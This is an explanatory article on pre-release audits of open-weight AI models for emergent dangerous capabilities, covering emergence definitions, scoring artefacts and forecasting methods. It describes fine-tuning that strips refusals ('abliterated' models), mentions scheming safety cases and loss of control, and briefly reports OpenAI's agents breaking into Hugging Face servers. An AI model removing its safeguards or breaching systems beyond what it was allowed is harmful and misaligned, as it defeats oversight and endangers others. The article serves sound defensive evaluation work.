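# Testing open-weight AI models for emergent capabilities before release

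## What open weights are and what an audit before release does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, among others, have released language models this way. Developers cannot get the copies back, so it is most useful to learn about a model's dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. In an audit before release, the developer or an outsider tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm. Emergent capabilities are difficult cases for an audit. They are roughly abilities that weaker models lack and that appear in a stronger model without anyone having predicted them, though researchers disagree about the exact definition.

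### From training data to weights

A language model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between units. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, from post-training, which prepares it for use.

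Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published nearly everything about it. The larger version has 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that its pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The model first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), learning to predict each from those before it. It then trained on two much smaller batches of text that the team had chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics, code and the handling of long documents. The result was a base model, good at continuing a text but only lightly trained to answer a user.

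Post-training took about nine more days. The team trained the base model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost about $2.75 million, not including the research to develop the training method.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 can fine-tune it from where the institute stopped, without paying for the 47 days of training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that fine-tuning a model to strip its safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the safeguards withstand thousands of training steps.

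A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. The institute also released these, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used the checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, to track how the model changed between stages of post-training. Auditors can use checkpoints in the same way. A copy from before safety training may show abilities that remain hidden in the finished model. But a base model follows instructions badly, so it can look weaker than it is.

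Few developers publish as much as the Allen Institute. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. Those omissions matter more to a scientist who wants to reproduce the model than to someone who wants to repurpose it, since repurposing requires only the weights. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

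### What the developer gives up

Most people use language models through online services, which keep the weights on computers the developer controls. The developer can filter requests and answers for dangerous content, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which people used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could see misuse on its own service, and it banned and reported accounts.

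A developer can also repair or withdraw a model it hosts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every old copy would have kept working.

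Developers also can't rely on filtering and monitoring after a model is downloaded. A filter that comes with the weights is a separate program that the user can leave switched off, and the developer cannot see what happens on a private computer. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A company that runs an open-weight model may have to supply its own safeguards, and many will, but a person planning an attack has no reason to.

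Hosting sites can partly limit misuse by taking a model down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The largest models also need expensive hardware and some skill to run and retrain, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect their misuse to concentrate among well-resourced actors. They make this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But they add that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, which people with no skill can then download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the spread.

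Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot go back to only serving the model online. Until then, it can retrain the model, delay it, give it to selected users, or offer it as an online service and publish the weights later. The test before release is therefore the last one whose result can lead the developer to withhold the model.

An audit that wrongly reports a danger does some harm, because withholding a model's weights also withholds their benefits. Researchers often need the weights to study how models work inside, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. Users can run a model on their own machines to keep sensitive data there, or adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect. Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models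 for part of its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In a July 2026 letter reported by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that open models let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open models make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

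### Capability, propensity and refusal

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Audits depend on this distinction. The ability to write working attack code is a capability, while a habit of declining such requests, or of guessing when the answer is out of reach, is a propensity. Test scores reflect both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's competence), and found that models with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways.

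Refusal is where this does most damage to an audit. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a model that cannot answer and a model that will not answer both score zero. Suppose an auditor puts the same 100 questions to two models and each refuses 95 of them. Let *r* be the share of questions a model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the questions it attempts. Its score is then

*s* = (1 − *r*) × *a*.

Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 questions. If one is right on 80 per cent of the questions it attempts and the other on 10 per cent, they score 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent overall, and both look harmless. If the refusals are removed and accuracy stays the same, the scores become 80 per cent and 10 per cent. The auditor cannot safely estimate accuracy from the five questions each model attempted, since five is very few and they are probably the mildest of the hundred.

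A developer has some control over *r* while it serves a model, but that control passes to the user once the model is downloaded. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. When CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for a model whose refusals someone has removed, it found more than 8,000 results, though many are presumably variants of the same few models. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training.

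Refusal rates still describe how a model will respond to ordinary users who run it as published, which matters for accidental harm and casual misuse, but they are very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing models with and without adversarial pressure on their safeguards. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

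### Auditors, access and the dangers they test for

The developer's own staff can do the audit. They have the weights, the training data and the checkpoints, but they also have a stake in the result. A developer can instead hire an outside evaluator such as Apollo Research, or let in a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the outputs; grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal state; and white-box access opens the model fully and allows fine-tuning. The time evaluators get also varies. Some have had more than 20 working days, while Apollo and the UK institute each had less than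 a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed-weight model from Anthropic.

Even with only black-box access, a helpful-only model, which is a version not trained to refuse, can help auditors tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. Reading the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering also helps, because it can reveal that a poor result came from reluctance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists helpful-only models, custom fine-tuning, training data and internal documents among the things auditors need for high-stakes questions, and finds that developers still decide what access auditors get.

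The argument for giving auditors white-box access is unusually strong for an open-weight release. Attackers will have the weights from the first day, so an auditor who can only send requests cannot test everything an attacker could do. Charnock and colleagues suggest the fullest access when a deployment decision depends on the evaluation, as it does before weights are released. The usual objection, that evaluators might leak or steal the weights, is much weaker when the developer plans to publish them anyway. It still applies to the training data, to any helpful-only version, and to a model that the developer may decide to withhold because of the audit.

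Governments in some places can also demand access to models. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's powers to request information, model access and recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can stop a developer from serving a model, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's machines.

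The same code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, settles which dangers an audit usually covers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where the tests mostly concern biology and chemistry;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
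- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour;
- loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

Propensity matters more for loss of control, because part of the worry is what a system would do without a malicious user. Under the code, developers examine both propensities and affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings and tools allow it to do. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they think open release amplifies, because they see no substantial evidence for including it. That is a fair reading of limited evidence, but if the evidence changed, a developer that cannot switch off copies of its model would have fewer remedies.

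### The order of an audit

The order of the steps matters because a developer that has already seen the results can be tempted to raise the threshold the model was supposed to stay below. A full audit runs roughly as follows.

1. The auditor and the developer write down what will count as an emergent capability. For each danger they fix a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold release.
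2. The auditor predicts from weaker models and earlier checkpoints which dangerous abilities the new model might have, and chooses tests for them.
3. The auditor tests the model as the developer intends to release it, using good prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most it can do.
4. The auditor fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, and tests again.
5. If the developer claims to have removed a dangerous capability, or to have kept it out of the training data, the auditor tries to bring it back.
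6. The auditor estimates what better tools and later modification could add after release, and allows a margin for it.
7. The developer compares the results with the thresholds and with what people can already obtain elsewhere, and decides whether to release the weights.
8. Before the weights go out, someone who did not run the tests checks whether the audit was good enough to support that decision, and whether changes to the model since testing call for another round.

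## Deciding what counts as an emergent capability

An auditor needs a definition of emergence before testing starts. Most discussions begin with the one Wei, Tay and colleagues give in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measure size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

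Wei and colleagues plot scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against the compute used in training. For GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI, the scores stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, the level used for the version with 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models follow the same pattern but rise at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights. So even for simple arithmetic, an auditor could not have used one family's turning point to predict the other's. Wei and colleagues accept this, and expect better training data, for example, to bring out an ability in a smaller model.

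### Four things people mean by "emergent"

The 2022 definition combines a jump in scores with a failure to foresee it, and people have since used the word more loosely. An auditor who reads that a capability is emergent could take it in any of these senses:

- a jump with scale, where scores stay flat across smaller models and then climb steeply;
- a failure of prediction, where a model turns out better at something than its developer expected;
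- an ability nobody trained for, which the model picked up as a by-product of learning to predict text;
- an ability hidden until elicited, which the model had all along but showed only when someone found the right prompt, tool or training.

A capability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, a steep jump is unsurprising if several other model families have already jumped at the same point, and a smooth rise can surprise a developer who expected performance to level off.

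It is often impossible to check whether anyone trained a model for a particular ability. Wei and colleagues describe the tasks in their survey as ones that developers had not explicitly included in pretraining, but the training text of a modern model is enormous and most developers don't publish it. The distinction hardly matters for a release decision, because an attacker can use a model's skill at finding software flaws just as well whether the developer trained it deliberately or it arose by accident.

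Hidden abilities matter because attackers can search for them too. Wei and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only once models reached roughly 100 billion weights. An auditor who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the gain. Some researchers take such results as a reason to drop the word "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who conclude that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mix of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is a model's use of examples in its prompt. They may be right about the mechanism, but an attacker can put examples in a prompt, so the auditor still has to test with examples.

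### Whether the scoring creates the jump

The best-known objection to emergence is that many jumps in capability with scale come from the way researchers score the answers, while the models themselves improve smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Their argument starts from the average error per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* that a model gets any one token right therefore rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and a test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the model's score is roughly

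accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*,

which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. If the researcher instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. Take one that needs ten correct steps in a row:

| Probability of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Success at the whole task |
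|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

To someone who looks only at the last column, the ability seems to appear suddenly from almost nothing. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. If a model succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, there is about a 55 per cent chance that it will fail all 100 attempts in a test and the auditor will record a zero.

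Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, performance rose steadily. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

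"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many claims of emergence came. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed cases. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model rates the right option highest. LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. With so many combinations of task, measure and model family, some would probably show a jump by chance.

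This is a strong case against reading much into the shape of a curve. It is also useful to an auditor, since scores for single steps can give warning while scores for the whole task are still zero. But Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some published examples of emergent abilities are artefacts, and they say explicitly that they are not ruling out such abilities in language models.

### Jumps that survive a finer measure

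One complaint is that the BIG-Bench analysis could miss real jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a score to detect emergence, which divides the range of results by a typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the cut-off, though most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

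Some jumps remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of by size. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.2 nats means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11 per cent. The team trained more than 30 models of between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks.

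Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four sets were English and Chinese versions of examinations and mathematical word problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the examinations, Du and colleagues also checked the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. A model can reach that value by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning any of the right ones.

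Du and colleagues therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition works well within one model family, but it is much less useful for comparing an open-weight model with another developer's model, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. They warn that loss values are not directly comparable across different training texts.

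Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps under a continuous measure, on the English examinations (a benchmark called MMLU) and on a test of common sense. Both are multiple-choice tests, as were the examinations for which Du and colleagues tried continuous measures. One possible explanation for the jumps is that the models knew some of the answers but had not yet learned how to pick a lettered option. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models of Du and colleagues improved from the start on a reading test with a very similar format. Still, the evidence for jumps under continuous measures is narrow, and most of it comes from tasks unlike those in a dangerous-capability test.

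The most important reply for an audit, which does not depend on these curves, is Snell and colleagues' point that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network, for example, either succeeds or fails. If an attack needs ten steps, society has reason to care about the last column of the table above, and the rise from 0.6 to 35 per cent is a real increase in danger even though nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

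Single steps still matter, because a model that gets nine out of ten right is a great help to someone who can find the mistake, though it is nearly useless to anyone else. An auditor should therefore report both the success rate on the whole task, which shows what the model can do alone, and the success rate on each step, which shows what it could do with a competent person and how close it is to completing the task without help.

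### Chance and the training run

All the curves so far are usually based on only one model at each size, which is a weakness because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to see how much the seed matters. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed. The split remained when the researchers scored each answer by the model's error on its worst token, a continuous measure, so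 all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, and a researcher who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a jump. Depending on the seed, the same experiment could produce a sudden jump or a nearly straight line. There was also a real minimum size below which no seed succeeded. A few succeeded just above it, well below the size at which most did.

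Repeating this with full-sized language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the version that has 500 million weights:

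- With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero.
- With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and the other reached 25 per cent or more, which is the score for guessing.
- With more than 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored at about the guessing level or above it.

The runs of the version with 1.5 billion weights did not split at the 10 per cent mixture, and consistently scored around or above the guessing level. However, these models were partly rebuilt, and the runs that scored near zero had not learned how to answer a multiple-choice question at all. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a real language model acquires a simple skill, but this does not establish that chance decides whether a model learns virology.

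In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined what changes inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from many stages of training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. In the main task, the model was given a string of numbers, then most of the same string again, and had to supply the last number.

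All ten models solved the task at 160 million weights and at 410 million. At smaller sizes, only some seeds ever did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds at any given size. The probability that a model assigned to the right number, which is also a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Finishing the repeated string takes a sparse attention pattern, which draws on only a few of those tokens, because the model has to find where the last few numbers occurred before, copy what followed, and ignore nearly everything else. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint that failed the task and gave it the attention patterns of up to 16 components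 from the first checkpoint that succeeded. With its weights otherwise unchanged, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. So it already had most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

They acknowledge the limits of their work. The models all have fewer than a billion weights, the tasks are elementary, and the main analysis follows a single example of each task because different examples emerge at different times. Nobody has trained ten copies of a frontier model to see whether they differ in their ability to plan a cyberattack. Larger models also acquired these skills more reliably, so chance may matter little for skills well within a large model's ability. I would not assume the same of the skills an audit tests, because those are near the limit of what current models can do, and in both studies results varied most between seeds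 when a skill was near the limit of the models' ability.

For an auditor, this weakens any inference from a model's siblings, meaning other models from the same family. A small sibling that fails a test may have had an unlucky seed. Another run of the same size and recipe is better evidence, but one run cannot show how often that recipe produces the ability. Even if ten such runs all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Developers can rarely afford ten runs, or even two. An earlier checkpoint helps because it shares the released model's seed, but the Pythia models went from failure to success between neighbouring checkpoints. The auditor therefore has to test the exact weights that the developer plans to publish. A sibling's success is more informative than its failure, because it shows that a model of that size can learn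 the ability and gives the auditor a reason to look for it in larger ones.

### A working definition

An audit needs a definition that two people can apply to the same results and get the same answer. This one draws on the findings above:

A capability counts as emergent if it matters for a capability threshold, was absent from earlier models or not predicted from them, and appears in the new model under a stated elicitation budget.

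Tying the definition to a capability threshold excludes the many abilities that are new but harmless from the audit. The definition doesn't require a jump in performance, so the auditor doesn't have to settle the argument about scoring. An ability can count whether or not anyone trained the model for it.

Elicitation is any effort to make a model show the most it can do, and the elicitation budget is the money, data, skill and time that go into it. Without a stated budget, "the model cannot do this" has no clear meaning. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings out an ability in models too weak to show it when prompted, so the same model can lack an ability under one budget and have it under another. Auditors should also compare old and new models under the same budget, or they may credit the new model with an improvement that came from better prompts.

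The definition covers capabilities only: "emergent misalignment", despite its name, is a propensity, the tendency of some models to misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning.

Word in Context, a test from the survey by Wei and colleagues, requires a model to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, using about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the redesign they had suggested, and PaLM beat chance. This is one of the clearest jumps on record. The ability was absent from earlier models, experts had misjudged what it would take, and the budget is easy to state. But an auditor can ignore it, because no developer has a threshold for telling word meanings apart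 and so it is not an emergent capability under the working definition.

An example of the second case is a network attack that needs ten steps, for which the developer has set the threshold at 30 per cent success. The previous model got each step right with probability 0.8 and so succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The developer expects the new model to reach 0.85 per step, or 20 per cent overall. Under the agreed budget, it reaches 0.9 and succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Each step improved only modestly and the previous model already had some of the ability, but the capability counts as emergent because the developer's prediction was too low and the threshold depends on this capability.

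If the developer had predicted 0.9, the capability would not count as emergent, but the model would still be over the threshold, and the developer would still have to add safeguards or withhold the weights. If the auditor had tested with a smaller budget, perhaps without tools, the new model might have scored only 0.8 on each step, and the auditor would have recorded no change from the previous model.

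## Predicting which capabilities to test for

Under the working definition, an auditor compares the new model with a prediction, so someone has to make the prediction before testing starts. Predictions also help the auditor choose what to test for, since nobody can test for everything. To make a prediction, the auditor works out which abilities a serious harm would require, then uses weaker models and earlier checkpoints to estimate which of those abilities the new model might have.

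### From a harm to a list of abilities

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test for, so the auditor starts with a specific way the harm could happen. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each scenario has an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack), for example a small criminal gang, a regional hospital, and software that locks the hospital's records until the hospital pays a ransom. The choice of actor matters because a skilled gang might need a model's help with one step, while beginners might need it for nearly every step. The methodology gives priority to attacks that were common in the past, which keeps the scenarios realistic. But past records can't include attacks that only AI makes possible, so the auditor has to add those separately.

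Next, the auditor lists the steps between the model and the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls this "risk pathway modeling" because the more familiar term, "threat modeling", implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

A model that helps with a hard step can add much more risk than one that helps with an easy step. Suppose a gang needs four steps to work in a row. Without AI, it succeeds at three of them 90 per cent of the time and at the fourth 10 per cent of the time, so its overall chance is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to only 8 per cent, while one that raised the hard step to 50 per cent would raise it to 36 per cent.

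*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for such bottlenecks in real attacks. It analyses more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. It uses these to assemble typical attack chains, identifies the stages where AI could do most to automate or simplify the work, and aims its tests at those stages. The instances show what people attempted with the models of the time, so an auditor needs to repeat the analysis as models improve.

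The auditor then breaks each bottleneck step into the abilities it requires and finds a task to measure each ability. If the real task would be dangerous to run, the auditor uses a proxy test, a safe task chosen because success on it suggests ability at the dangerous one. Meta's safety framework is similar. Meta first checks whether a model has all the "enabling capabilities" for a scenario and, if it does, tests whether the model could uniquely enable that scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta 50 per cent for how precisely it defines this method, because Meta does not list the steps in each pathway. Requiring every capability before testing further is also risky, because a person can supply one that the model lacks.

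A model that is no more capable than a competent criminal might still let that criminal attack a hundred hospitals instead of one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats this greater throughput as a separate way for AI to increase risk. To detect it, the auditor has to record the time and cost of each success as well as the success rate.

One team will probably miss some pathways to severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers checked Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims. DeepMind assumed that severe harm required both stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The reviewers drew up their own pathways to see whether any required neither, and pointed out that ordinary unreliability could also cause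 severe harm. They recommend that reviewers always draw up their own pathways and compare them with the developer's. This comparison is especially worthwhile for an open-weight release, because the auditor will not test for an ability that appears in nobody's pathway.

### Why scores at chance are hard to extrapolate

For each ability on the list, the auditor looks at how weaker models performed. If some of them have some of the ability, the auditor can often extend the trend to the new model. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted performance on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Prediction is much harder if every weaker model scores at chance.

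A simple formula shows why. Snell and colleagues describe performance on a task as

Perf = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is a model's pretraining loss, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *B* is the score for guessing and *A* is how fast the score rises afterwards. Suppose guessing earns 25 per cent, a model with a loss of 1.75 nats scores 30, and one with a loss of 1.70 scores 35. The score rises by 5 points for every 0.05 nats, so *A* is 100 and *E* is 1.80. An auditor can now estimate the score at a loss of 1.60, which is 45.

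If both models had scored 25, the auditor would know only that *E* is no higher than 1.70. The data would be equally consistent with the ability appearing at 1.69, at 1.40 or never.

Sometimes a finer measurement reveals a trend that the ordinary score misses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that Hu and colleagues developed to measure very small probabilities of success. A model that solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 1,000 will probably both score zero on a short test, but with enough attempts an auditor can see the tenfold improvement and extrapolate from it. The method is much less useful for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses obscure a small real ability. Du and colleagues also found that some scores stay flat even under continuous measures.

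### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues get round the flat line by fine-tuning the weaker models. The more examples they use, the weaker the models in which the ability appears. They replace the fixed turning point *E* with one that depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

Perf = *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, with *E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

The second equation is called an emergence law. The researcher estimates *k*, *α* and *C* from results. Since a weaker model has a higher loss, a rise in *E*(*D*) means weaker models can show the ability.

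To use the law, an auditor fine-tunes a series of weak models or checkpoints on different amounts of data and tests each one. The auditor then fits *A*, *B*, *k*, *α* and *C* to all the results together, sets *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, usually a handful, and calculates the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

Suppose the fit uses natural logarithms and gives *k* = 0.05, *α* = 1, *C* = 1.70, *A* = 100 and *B* = 25. These numbers are invented. The table compares a current model that has a loss of 1.90 with a planned one expected to reach 1.70.

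| Examples (*D*) | Turning point *E*(*D*) | Score at loss 1.90 | Score at loss 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.78 | 25 | 33 |
| 55 | 1.90 | 25 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 2.045 | 39.5 | 59.5 |

With five examples, the current model scores at chance because its loss of 1.90 is above the turning point, *E*(*D*), of 1.78. It starts to score above chance at about 55 examples, where *E*(*D*) reaches 1.90. With 1,000 examples, it scores 25 + 100 × (2.045 − 1.90), or about 39.5. The planned model should score about 33 with five examples, so even before it is trained, the auditor can expect it to have the ability.

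For an open-weight release, the column for the current model is as important as the forecast. A model that performs at chance when prompted may still succeed after fine-tuning. An auditor who tried only five examples would report that this model lacked the ability, but someone who downloaded it and had 1,000 examples would find otherwise.

A small rise in score after fine-tuning isn't always a sign of ability, however. Snell and colleagues found that even the weakest models often improved slightly, which they attribute mostly to trivial patterns such as which answer is most common. On one mathematics test, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 per cent. They added a term to the formula to allow for this. An auditor can check for it by comparing the fine-tuned model's score with the best score possible from giving the same answer every time.

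### How well the emergence law has worked

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They chose four tasks: MMLU, an exam benchmark; GSM8K, a set of school math problems; CommonsenseQA; and CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, all of which scored at or near chance when prompted, and used checkpoints of the two larger models to find where each ability actually appeared.

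Using checkpoints from one training run instead of many separate models made this practical. This substitution was reasonable because the link between loss and performance that Du and colleagues reported also held after fine-tuning. The most informative results came from the smallest amounts of data that still produced an improvement, often a few hundred examples.

For all four tasks, the predicted turning point fell within 0.1 nats of the true one. The team then removed the better checkpoints to see how early it could have made a successful prediction. For MMLU and GSM8K, models trained with about a quarter of the compute that the ability required were enough (a lead of 4.3 and 3.9 times, respectively). The lead was only 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. All of these leads are smaller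 than the eightfold step in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM.

The team also tried a harder task, the APPS programming problems. All three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed when prompted, and the largest, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems. Fine-tuning again moved the turning point towards weaker models. From the fit, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear when the loss fell about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which corresponds to about 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data. An error of 0.1 nats is not small for large models, since by this estimate 0.15 nats separates a model with 70 billion weights from one more than four times as big.

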